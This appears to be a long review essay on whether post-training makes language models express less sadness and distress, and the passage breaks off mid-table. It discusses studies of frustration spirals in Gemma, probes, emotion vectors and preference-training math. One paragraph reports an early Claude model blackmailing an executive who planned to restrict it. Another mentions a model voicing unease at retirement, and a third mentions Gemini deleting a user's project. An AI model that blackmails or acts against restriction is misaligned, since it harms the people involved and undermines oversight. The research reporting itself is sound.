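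Post-training may also make chatbots agreeable, even when they play patients. Trainees and counsellors who used the simulator in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found its patients realistic but wanted more resistance and ambivalence. The paper cites earlier work in attributing this agreeableness to RLHF. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) similarly blames a compliance bias in aligned models. An agreeable patient will accept a counsellor's encouragement and soon start to feel better, which would produce the trajectory in PSI-Bench.

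This habit would come from post-training, but not necessarily from safety training, since developers reward cooperation on every sort of task. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found that base models imitated people in ordinary dialogue more accurately and with more variety than their instruct versions did. The dialogues were not specifically about depression, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not safety training alone.

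### Why successful retraining does not identify the cause

Eeyore's improvement after retraining does not show that safety training had suppressed depressive speech. Training on 3,000 good sea shanties would probably improve a chatbot that wrote them poorly, even if safety training had never affected that skill.

Eeyore's conversations contained examples of how people talk about depression, and pretraining may not have supplied enough of these. They taught the model to answer as a client instead of an assistant, and they may also have weakened an aversion to bleak language that came from safety training. Each of these could have made the final model sound more like a depressed person.

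Retraining also seems to leave traces of the starting model. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models to imitate chatbot users and found that those built from base models generally did better than those built from instruct models. This comparison again does not separate safety training from the rest of post-training. To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues would have needed to have a helpful-only version of Llama play the same patients before any retraining on depressive speech.

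## The same model before and after post-training

Testing the post-training claim requires comparing an instruct model with its own base model. The two share their pretraining, so if they write differently on the same task, post-training is the likely cause.

It is hard to find a task that both versions treat the same way. When asked for the letter a mother writes after her child's funeral, an instruct model writes the letter, but a base model may continue with nine more requests, as if completing a list of creative writing exercises.

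### Distress under repeated rejection

The most detailed comparison comes from Soligo and colleagues. They began with reports that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had written self-loathing messages and deleted a user's project after failing at a task. To provoke such outbursts, they gave nine instruct models a task and rejected every answer, over conversations of three to eight turns.

About 70% of the 4,000 answers collected from each model were attempts at number puzzles with no solution. In one puzzle, the model had to make exactly 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without any step that produced 150, and was falsely told that a solution existed. Other tests used factual questions, such as the capital of France, or ordinary requests from WildChat. Most rejections of the models' answers were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but one test used aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic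 ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer from 0 to 10 based on its most negative quote. "I am confused" scores 1 or 2, "I am going insane" scores 5 or 6, and the same words four times in a row score 9 or 10. Scores of 5 or more counted as high frustration. Only explicitly frustrated, angry or distressed wording raises the score, so the mother's passage about ironing school shirts would score 0.

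Google's open Gemma models expressed much more frustration than most of the others. The 27-billion-parameter model's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached high frustration. One answer that scored 10 included "I give up. Seriously." and ended in a row of crying emojis. The Gemini models also showed raised distress, but without Gemma's incoherent breakdowns. All the other models had a high-frustration rate below 1%.

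Some of the judge's ratings were odd. It gave a 5 to a GPT-5.2 answer about a geometry problem in which a radius would have to "expand violently", and a 0 to a Gemma answer containing "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Such errors hardly matter when one model scores 70% and another below 1%, but if two models both score low, a few misjudged answers could account for all the high ratings.

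Two further tests helped explain Gemma's distress. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral remarks such as "Continue", frustration scores on the puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7, so failure alone was not enough to cause the distress. When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier answers from it, about 14% of answers showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see them. Much of the distress therefore built up because Gemma was continuing its own distressed text. A model writing a single letter has less of its own emotional text to build on.

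### Giving both versions the same opening

Base models are not trained to answer in a chat, so Soligo and colleagues could not simply run the same test on them. They used *prefilling* instead, which means writing the start of an answer and letting the model continue it. A model can do this both before and after post-training.

The researchers chose 20 highly frustrated answers by Gemma's instruct model, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions. They cut off each puzzle answer at two points: after 20 tokens, while the wording was still neutral, and just before the first emotional words. They cut off the text answers only at the later point. Claude then paraphrased these openings to make them sound less like Gemma. The base and instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3.1 continued every opening 50 times, and the judge scored only the new text.

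The three base models were broadly similar. None averaged more than 1.5 on the puzzles. On the text questions, average scores ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. High frustration appeared in 5% of Qwen's continuations, 8% of Gemma's and 14% of OLMo's.

Post-training made Qwen and OLMo express less frustration and Gemma express more. From the neutral openings, Gemma's instruct model produced high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo. So for expressed frustration, the post-training claim holds for Qwen and OLMo but not for Gemma. Whatever safety training Gemma received did not stop the rest of its post-training from increasing the distress it expressed.

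The size of Gemma's increase is less certain than its direction. With ten neutral openings and 50 continuations of each, 6% is about 30 continuations and 2% is about 10, so a single opening could account for most of the difference. The researchers had also selected openings from answers in which Gemma's instruct model went on to express frustration, and paraphrasing the openings changes their style but doesn't correct for that selection. The rejection tests don't have this problem, because each model responded to its own earlier answers. In those tests, Gemma's instruct model still showed far more distress than Qwen's or OLMo's.

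The distress in this study is mostly frustration, which the models express in the assistant's voice. Developers have good reason to want a chatbot to stay calm when a user says it is wrong, but that calm may not carry over to how it writes a grieving mother in a story. Soligo and colleagues also had no versions of the models saved partway through post-training, so they could not tell which stage had raised or lowered the distress. They suggest looking for the cause in OLMo, whose training is open to study.

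### Calming Gemma with 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues then tried to remove Gemma's distress. They first added reassurance to the prompts, telling the model that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win. In three-turn conversations this lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of answers still showed high frustration.

The researchers used the reassured model's calm answers as training data. They kept conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout and deleted the reassurance from them. For DPO, they trained Gemma to prefer 280 calm answers over frustrated answers to the same puzzles. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained Gemma to imitate 650 calm answers, mixed with 500 ordinary examples.

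Direct preference optimization (DPO) cut the average rate of high-frustration answers from 35% to 0.3%. Although every preference pair used in training came from a number puzzle, distress also fell on factual questions and everyday requests. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not drop.

Of the 280 rejected answers, 247 were only moderately frustrated, scoring 3 or 4, and 33 scored 5 or more. Training mostly against moderate frustration was therefore enough to remove nearly all of the extreme kind. A developer who gently favours calm answers could eliminate extreme ones without ever showing the model an example of them.

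The researchers also had another model try to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration over as many as 20 turns. The depression score is the most relevant here because it covers sadness, hopelessness and worthlessness. The original Gemma scored highest on everything except anger. DPO brought its scores down to about the level of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, so training on arithmetic also reduced expressions of hopelessness. However, the provoking model had instructions to avoid role-play, so these responses were also in the assistant's own voice.

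Supervised fine-tuning failed. A second set of training answers, written in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, even made Gemma slightly more distressed. The fine-tuned models also wrote much longer answers:

| Version of Gemma | Words per answer, puzzles with varied rejections | Words per answer, text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 447 | 321 |
| After DPO | 433 | 342 |
| After fine-tuning on calm answers | 836 | 481 |
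| After fine-tuning on teacher-style answers | 1,074 | 704 |

Soligo and colleagues suggest that the extra text gave the models more room to express emotion. Their scoring method would magnify this effect, because the judge rates only the worst quote. If every 100 words carried a 5% chance of a highly frustrated remark, a 447-word answer would contain at least one about 20% of the time and a 1,074-word answer about 42% of the time, despite being equally frustrated per word. The difference in training methods may also matter, because DPO presents frustrated answers as something to avoid, while imitation only makes calm answers more likely.

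None of the 280 pairs concerned suicide, self-harm or any other danger. A developer can therefore reduce the distress a model expresses across many topics without safety training, by training it to prefer calm answers. But this also makes it more plausible that safety training could have the same effect. If training on arithmetic puzzles can change how a model responds to criticism of its answers about France, training on conversations with suicidal users might change how it writes about funerals.

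The calmed model could still express extreme distress. The researchers took answers that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end and had the models continue them. The calmed model's continuations still showed high frustration 38% of the time, less often than the original Gemma's but about as often as the base model's. DPO had made Gemma much less likely to start spiraling, but none of the models consistently recovered once a spiral had begun.

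If sadness works the same way, a chatbot might write a mild funeral letter from scratch but continue a raw one in a fairly raw tone. This is a reason for caution about continuation studies such as Mansfield and colleagues'.

### Style and sentiment

Other comparisons of base and instruct models use ordinary writing but do not measure distress. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of British texts and compared each continuation with the author's own. They combined 67 features of grammar and vocabulary into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is and whether it is "involved" (personal and interactive) or mainly informative.

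The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a base model, matched human style most closely. On average, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. Most models shifted from involved writing towards informative writing, which is less suited to an intimate letter.

The effect of post-training can depend on genre. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version designed to continue text. On the involved and narrative dimensions, the two differed mainly in fiction and barely differed in news and academic prose. This suggests that studies of news could miss much of how post-training changes fiction. The text-continuing version also went through RLHF, so it is not a true base model, and the comparison probably understates the effect of post-training.

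One of the paper's examples comes from a memoir passage about the word "hope". The human author argues that wishing for something drives hope further away. The base Llama model continues with a doctor who talks about patients saved by a dose of hope. GPT-4.5 calls hope "brave, grounding, life-giving". GPT-4.5's version somewhat resembles the flattened funeral letter, but one illustrative example can't show how common this is.

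The base models continued the text, while the instruct models also received a system prompt asking for the same style and at least 5,000 words. Some of the gap between base and instruct models may therefore come from the prompt. Replacing the short system prompt with ChatGPT's long standard one changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's style considerably, without further training.

*Llama 2* (2023) includes an early comparison of sentiment between the pretrained and chat versions of a family of models released by Meta. Meta had both versions complete the openings of encyclopedia sentences about different groups of professions, then averaged the sentiment scores of the completions. Higher scores are more positive.

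| Professions | 13B pretrained | 13B chat | 34B pretrained | 34B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Writing | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Professional drivers | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Nursing | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Corporate titles | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 18 groups | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The chat version was more positive for 15 of the 18 groups at the smaller size and for all 18 at the larger one. Mental health professions had the biggest increase at both sizes. Safety training may explain this, since safety examples about suicide and self-harm often mention counsellors and therapists. But the increase doesn't show that the model expresses less sadness, because a sentence about therapists who "support" and "care for" people will score as positive even if the model uses sad words as much as before.

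### What probes can detect

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model before it writes anything. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and updates that list layer by layer. The small Llama model discussed below has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a passage depicts grief. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

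$$
P(\text{grief}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)
$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula. If the formula works on passages that the researchers did not use to fit it, the model's activity must carry information about grief. But the model may still be unable to write about grief convincingly, just as a reader can recognise grief in a novel without being able to write it well.

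*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used probes to test whether models register an emotion when the text doesn't name it. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that depict eight emotions without emotion words. In one, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a photograph and a small urn at the other place. The scene conveys grief in the same way as the mother's calm passage.

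The probes' accuracy is scored from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the probes identified which of the eight emotions a scene depicted, they scored 0.988 on the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.981 on the instruct version, a difference well within the margin of error. On passages that did contain emotion words, they scored 1.000 on both versions. The result agrees with Zhang and Zhong's finding that probes work about as well after post-training as before, and it counts against the idea that post-training makes a model unable to recognise sadness.

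Post-training changed how the models' internal activity was organized by emotion. Llama's base version broadly grouped passages by whether they named an emotion or only implied one, whatever the emotion was. In the instruct version, named and implied grief produced more similar activity. Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern, with the base version grouping passages by emotion more clearly than the instruct version did. Keeman treats these patterns as tentative because they rest on few scenes. The probes also distinguish grief from rage but not intense grief from mild grief, so they can't show whether the extremes remained after post-training.

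*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) also found that the effect depends on the model family. Jeong had models write stories about 20 emotions and calculated an *emotion vector* for each, which is the direction in which the model's activity shifts when it writes about that emotion. If the vectors for different emotions point in similar directions, the model represents those emotions similarly. The average similarity between vectors fell after post-training from 0.63 to 0.44 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.53 to 0.49 in Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed in Mistral 7B (0.439 and 0.442).

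Post-training did not make the emotions less distinct in any of these models, and it made them more distinct in the Llama models. Part of that increase may be because base models are worse at following a request to write a story about a given emotion. Jeong also rescaled every vector to the same length, which discards information about strength, so we can't tell from this comparison whether post-training made a model represent all of its emotions more weakly while keeping them distinct.

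### A gloomier Claude

A study by Anthropic does measure strength, and its results don't fit a simple story of suppressed sadness. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion *e*, they took the average activity during its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

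$$
v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}
$$

They then measured how closely the model's activity just before the assistant's reply pointed in the direction of *v_e*. In a separate test, measurements taken at that point predicted the emotional tone of the reply, with a correlation of 0.87.

They took these readings in the base model and in the finished Claude, using both neutral and emotionally difficult questions. Post-training increased the readings for "sad", "gloomy", "brooding", "vulnerable" and "reflective", and reduced those for "exuberant", "playful", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". The model moved towards quiet, unpleasant emotions and away from loud ones, both pleasant and unpleasant.

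The replies changed in the same direction. When a user asked how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would retire it, the base model said it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the finished model said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

Whether this counts as dampening depends on the definition of extreme sadness. Post-training pushed Claude away from extreme sadness if the term means very unpleasant and highly activated, but may have pushed Claude towards it if the term means only very unpleasant. If the same shift extends to characters, the mother who howls on the hall floor would become rarer and the mother who irons school shirts more common.

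The same emotions tended to rise on both the difficult and the neutral questions (the correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.90), although the changes were somewhat larger on the difficult ones. If training on suicide and self-harm had caused the shift, we might expect it mainly on distressing topics. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have steered Claude away from both flattery and defensiveness, which would affect its tone on any subject. But they did not test individual stages of training, and safety examples could also have a general effect.

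The study covers a single model. Its prompts were about situations specific to an AI assistant, so the results provide little direct evidence about characters. The comparison also depends on each vector meaning the same thing in the base model as in the post-trained one.

### Removed or masked

If post-training does turn a model's raw funeral letters into mild ones, it might have *removed* the internal activity that leads to raw grief in the letters, so that the activity no longer arises when the model writes. Or it might have *masked* that activity, so that it arises as before, with or without any feeling, but later processing keeps it out of the words.

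Soligo and colleagues ran two tests on their calmed Gemma, and both suggested removal. First, they repeated the DPO training on only certain layers. Training the last 20 layers, where the model selects its next word, did not calm Gemma enough. Training only layers 30 to 35, near the middle, worked almost as well as training all the layers. If DPO had only made Gemma's word choice calmer at the last step, training the late layers should have been enough.

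The second test measured how strongly activity in the middle layers pointed towards each of about 1,200 emotion words, compared with its usual level in everyday chats. The original and calmed models processed the same frustrated answers, so calmer text could not explain any difference between them. In one long conversation, anger in the original model averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, and sadness had replaced it by the end of the conversation. In the calmed model, neither rose above 0.2. Across 12 conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations in the original model and 0.5 in the calmed model.

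The reading on the second test could fall simply because DPO had made emotion words less likely, since the test measures how close the model's activity is to producing those words. Other activity related to distress could remain. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotion is hard to detect because there is no independent record to check a measurement against. The 38% of continuations that stayed highly frustrated also suggest that DPO weakened the activity without erasing it.

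Sofroniew and colleagues tried to detect emotions that characters do not show. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. On new dialogues with hidden emotions, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, its strongest readings came from passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues, and researchers still lack a reliable detector for hidden emotion.

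Some evidence suggests that calm wording can accompany a strong internal signal. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI assistant and learned that an executive who planned to restrict it was having an affair. It sent him a professional-sounding email that amounted to blackmail. The signal for "desperate" was high while the model reasoned toward that decision. When the researchers used a method called *steering* to strengthen the signal artificially, the model resorted to blackmail more often, so the signal affected what the model did.

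Steering could also help show whether post-training removed the grief signal behind a funeral letter or only masked it. Researchers would first measure the signal in the base and instruct models just before each begins the letter. If post-training removed the signal, it should be weaker in the instruct model, and restoring it to the base model's level should make the letter raw again. If post-training only masked it, the signal should be about as strong in both models, even though the instruct model's letter is mild.

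Third, the model may still be able to produce both the signal and the words, but not do so by default. If so, a short instruction or a raw opening line would bring them back, as when Zhang and Zhong's four-word prompt made sad replies nearly six times as common.

The distinction also matters to developers who want calmer models. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotion might teach it to conceal its internal states, and that this could spread to other kinds of secrecy. They have not shown that this happens. In the calmed Gemma, the internal signals fell along with the expressed distress, which is some evidence against concealment in that model.

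## Experiments that vary preference training, safety training or guardrails

To find out which part of post-training makes a chatbot's sadness milder, researchers have to change one part and keep the rest the same. The closest experiments measure related outcomes, such as the sentiment of summaries, answers to mood questionnaires or beliefs about minds.

### Summaries that lose their emotion

Preference training can flatten emotion even when its purpose is unrelated to safety. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained models built on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that a classifier had found clearly positive or clearly negative. They started with supervised fine-tuning, then applied preference training using either DPO or RLHF. The RLHF runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning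 algorithm.

RLHF adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]
$$

Here *x* is a post, *y* is a summary the model writes, and *R* is the reward, a second model's prediction of how much people would like the summary. As in the DPO formula, the fraction compares the model in training with a frozen copy, here of the fine-tuned model. 𝔼 is an average over many posts and summaries. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero only when they match. The second term therefore penalizes drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

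After training, a classifier scored the sentiment of each summary. Krasitskii and colleagues calculated the variance of the scores, which is the square of their standard deviation.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
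| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

Three human annotators also judged 50 pairs of summaries, and their average rating for emotional expression fell from 3.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.1 after RLHF.

A fall in variance from 0.210 to 0.121 is a 24% fall in standard deviation. If the spread of the human texts in the earlier bell-curve example shrank by that much and the average stayed the same, the number of extremely sad texts per 10,000 would drop from 228 to about 42. Training a model to write better summaries could therefore remove most extreme texts, even without any safety examples.

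The result is only loosely connected to sadness. The variance covers positive and negative sentiment together, and people who want a summary of a distressed post may prefer one that focuses on the facts. Krasitskii and colleagues report no margins of error and leave open whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing.

### Why the KL penalty is an unlikely cause

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute most of the flattening to the KL penalty. They think emotional words are risky choices and the penalty steers the model towards safer, neutral ones. Their results seem consistent with this, since variance fell as the penalty's strength, β, rose. But the KL penalty discourages departures from the fine-tuned model, which wrote the most emotional summaries in the experiment, so a stronger penalty ought to preserve that emotion.

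We can check this by rearranging the objective. For any one post, it equals

$$
J = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}
$$

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is never negative, so *J* is largest when the divergence is zero. That happens when the model matches π\*. The best policy, in other words, is the fine-tuned model's own distribution with each summary's probability multiplied by *e* to the power *R*/β.

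Suppose the fine-tuned model writes only two summaries of a post about a funeral and writes them equally often. The neutral one has a reward of 1 and the emotional one a reward of 0. The best policy writes the emotional summary with probability

$$
\frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\beta}}
$$

| β | Share of emotional summaries |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 45% |

In this example, the reward causes the flattening. With a weak penalty, the reward nearly eliminates the emotional summary. As the penalty grows, the emotional summary's share returns towards the fine-tuned model's 50%.

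A different reward would not reverse the conclusion. If people preferred the emotional summary, the best policy would write it more than half the time, and a stronger penalty (a higher β) would bring that share down toward 50% but never below it. In the experiment, every variance after preference training was below the fine-tuned model's 0.210, and raising β lowered it further. With many possible summaries, variance could dip over a narrow range of β before rising, but it would still have to approach 0.210 once β was large enough. Runs at β = 1 and β = 5 would be an easy test of this.

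Real training may also fall short of the best policy. PPO estimates the penalty from a sample of the model's own summaries. If the software generates those summaries with different settings from those it uses to calculate probabilities, the estimated penalty can turn negative and act as a reward, which a larger β magnifies. This would not explain the results for standard DPO, which trains on fixed pairs. DPO has the same best policy in theory, and its variance also fell as β rose, though less steeply. Using the wrong frozen copy could affect both methods. If the copy were more neutral than the fine-tuned model, a stronger penalty would pull the summaries towards neutral.

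Alternatively, the paper may use its measure in two ways. It describes emotion as most suppressed in Finnish and Hungarian, but its figures for those languages (0.163 and 0.175) are higher than for English (0.121). That would make sense if the figures measured lost emotion instead of remaining variance. If the figures for β also measured lost emotion, a larger β would preserve more emotion, as the theory predicts. But the fine-tuned model has the highest figure of all, so it would have lost the most emotion. The human ratings contradict that, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

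Krasitskii and colleagues also analyzed the training updates to argue that the KL penalty was the main cause of the suppressed emotion. They split each update into contributions from the reward, the KL penalty and clipping, which is PPO's limit on how much a single update can change the model. They then calculated whether each contribution made emotional words more or less likely. Their evidence is that 82% of the KL penalty's total contribution made emotional words less likely. But the figures for clipping and the reward are 75% and 58%. The three add up to 215%, so each must be a share of that component's own total, and comparing them can't show which component suppressed emotion most.

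The attempted repair is harder to dismiss. When the researchers relaxed the KL penalty on emotional words, variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on the degree of relaxation, and the average human rating rose to 2.9. Measured by variance, this recovered 42% or 52% of what RLHF had removed, although the paper reports reductions in drift of only 18% and 22%. The recovery appears to support their explanation that the KL penalty causes the flattening. In theory, though, relaxing the penalty on emotional words should leave them less protected against a reward that favours neutral ones. Until someone resolves this conflict, the experiment is decent evidence that preference training can flatten summaries, but poor evidence that the KL penalty is the cause. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also contribute, because their repair was incomplete.

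### What raters reward

If the reward flattens emotion, the cause may lie in the ratings behind it, since raters may simply find milder writing more pleasant.

Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) examined ratings of this kind in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,394 people from 74 countries had with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, people saw two to four responses and rated each on a 100-point scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A classifier estimated how likely each response was to show each of several qualities, and the researchers tested which qualities predicted high ratings when the others were held equal.

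Reasoning and nuance mattered most. The estimated odds of getting the top rating were 2.8 times as high for a response that certainly had both as for one that certainly had neither. On the same comparison, compassion raised scores by about 19% and personal storytelling lowered them by about 48%. Toxicity also lowered scores, though toxic responses had somewhat better odds of getting the top rating in conversations about controversial subjects.

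These preferences would probably count against the mother's raw letter. The classifier's definition of nuance involves several points of view, and the line "I hate everyone who drove home today with their children in the back" has only one. The letter also depends on personal detail, such as the shoes by the door. The flattened letter balances hard days against love and comfort, which is closer to what people rewarded.

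However, people may dislike personal stories from a chatbot because a chatbot has no life to tell stories about. They might still welcome such stories in a letter they had asked it to write for a character. PRISM's conversations began with an open choice of subject, a controversial topic or the participant's own values, so they are weak evidence of how people rate fiction. Kyrychenko and colleagues also did not measure sadness or pleasantness, so their results make it plausible that raters prefer composed answers but do not show whether raters prefer cheerful letters.

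Even a slight preference could have a large effect on extremes. Suppose sadness scores from the fine-tuned model follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reward falls by *c* for each extra point of sadness. The best policy from the previous calculation then has the same spread but a lower mean:

$$
\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu - \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\beta}
$$

If scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and β = 0.1, a reward that falls by only 0.025 per point lowers the mean to 2. The number of texts per 10,000 that score above 7 drops from 228 to 62. A developer may stop training before the model shifts that much.

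This formula also suggests how to distinguish a preference for pleasant text from a preference for neutral text. A steady preference for pleasant text moves all the scores in one direction without changing their variance, at least until they bunch up at the end of the scale. A preference for neutral text pulls the scores of both sad and joyful texts towards the middle, which reduces the variance. Krasitskii and colleagues' summaries fit the second pattern better.

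They suggest that disagreement between raters could produce this effect. For example, half the raters might give a raw letter 9 out of 10 and half might give it 3, while everyone gives the mild letter 7. The raw letter loses because it averages only 6. If raters instead chose directly between the two letters, the vote would be a tie, so the effect depends partly on how developers collect and combine judgements.

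Neither kind of preference requires the training pairs to mention sadness, as Soligo and colleagues' 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles showed.

### Irritability and anxiety questionnaires

The University of Toronto's *New Publication in npj Digital Medicine* describes a study that looked at safety more directly. Teferra and colleagues (2026) gave three irritability questionnaires to four models, both normally and after prompts meant to irritate them. They classed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having strong guardrails, and Grok 3 mini and Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral as having weak ones.

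After the provocation, irritability scores rose in the models with weak guardrails and fell in those with strong guardrails, including GPT-4o, which scored zero on all three questionnaires. Teferra and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms suppress and even reverse emotional reactions.

The study compared four models from four developers, not the same model with and without guardrails. The models also differ in size, training data and personality, any of which could affect their answers. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but a p-value that small must come from treating many answers as separate evidence. With only four models, the two labeled "strong" would be the calmest two about one time in six even if the labels had nothing to do with irritability.

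Papers define "guardrail" differently. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey of the field, uses it only for protections around a finished model, while *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* also includes filtered training data and fine-tuning. Teferra and colleagues' labels seem similarly broad, since they describe whole models. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of safety training from that of a filter, a system prompt or the rest of post-training. The Nous model's full name ends in "dpo", which shows that it had gone through preference training, yet it still became more irritable.

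*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* tested whether guardrails discouraged cheating in a die-rolling task by varying the instructions and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. A cleaner experiment on sad letters could use the same approach, keeping the model fixed, adding or removing a safety instruction, and scoring the letters. This would measure the effect of that instruction, but not of the safety training already in the model.

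GPT-4o may also have scored zero because it tends not to claim feelings. Answering "not at all" to every question about its own anger would give it the lowest score even if it could write an angry character. The scores also measure irritability rather than sadness, and developers have more reason to discourage a chatbot from snapping at users than from writing a sad letter for them.

GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reacted very differently to another kind of prompt. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave it a standard anxiety questionnaire that scores from 20 to 80. In one condition, they put a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, before each question. In another, they added a relaxation exercise after the account.

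| Text before the questions | Average score | What the score means in people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| Trauma story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| Trauma story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Moderate to high anxiety |

Every trauma story produced higher scores than the neutral texts. After a story about military combat, GPT-4 averaged 77.2, close to the maximum. OpenAI had already given the model safety training, which did not prevent it from reporting extreme distress.

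The contrast with GPT-4o is probably due in part to who is speaking in the prompts. Irritating prompts address the chatbot, which has a role to maintain. A trauma story has a frightened narrator who says "I", and the questionnaire that follows also uses the first person, with statements such as "I am tense". GPT-4 may have answered partly as the narrator, despite instructions to describe its "current state". If so, the study is closer to role-play than it first appears, and its results are consistent with those from simulated patients, who reported nearly every symptom of depression.

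The stories contain a small hint of dampening. Ben-Zion and colleagues based the military story on an account that psychologists and psychiatrists use in training. GPT-4 drafted the other four as variations on it, and two of the researchers edited them. Those four led to averages of 61.6 to 71.4, compared with 77.2 for the military story. GPT-4 may have written milder accounts than the original, but the difference could also come from the events described, such as a car accident rather than combat. One original story is too few to tell which.

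Ben-Zion and colleagues tested only one model and did not vary its safety training. Their results show that prompts can strongly change a chatbot's reported mood, so it is risky to attribute differences between models to their guardrails.

### Reducing the safety effect within one model

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of three small instruct models to reduce the effect of safety training, without retraining them. They compared each model with its unaltered version, which avoided the problem of comparing different chatbots. In a second intervention, they strengthened the activity associated with claiming to be conscious.

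They were mainly interested in what models believe about minds. One question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, was whether the model was sentient, meaning able to feel things such as pleasure and pain.

| Model | Original | Safety effect reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.95 | 6.43 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.03 | 7.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Reducing the safety effect made all three models more likely to claim feelings, though by very different amounts. The models also attributed more mind to animals, machines and natural things such as the ocean. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) also reports that safety training makes models attribute less mind to a broad range of things.

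Ratings of human minds were the exception. Their average, which included a question about whether people experience emotions, rose only from 7.00 to 7.57, which could be due to chance. Performance on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly either. Safety training may therefore affect what a chatbot writes as itself much more than what it writes as a character, since a model that denies having feelings can still attribute them to a bereaved mother.

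Kim and colleagues also asked the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Twenty-eight were about feelings, including whether respondents sometimes think they are "no good at all", and 12 were about hope and optimism. They again used KL divergence, this time to measure how far each model's answers were from the distribution of people's answers. The table shows how much the gap shrank, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

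| Questions | Safety effect reduced | Consciousness claims strengthened |
|---|---|---|
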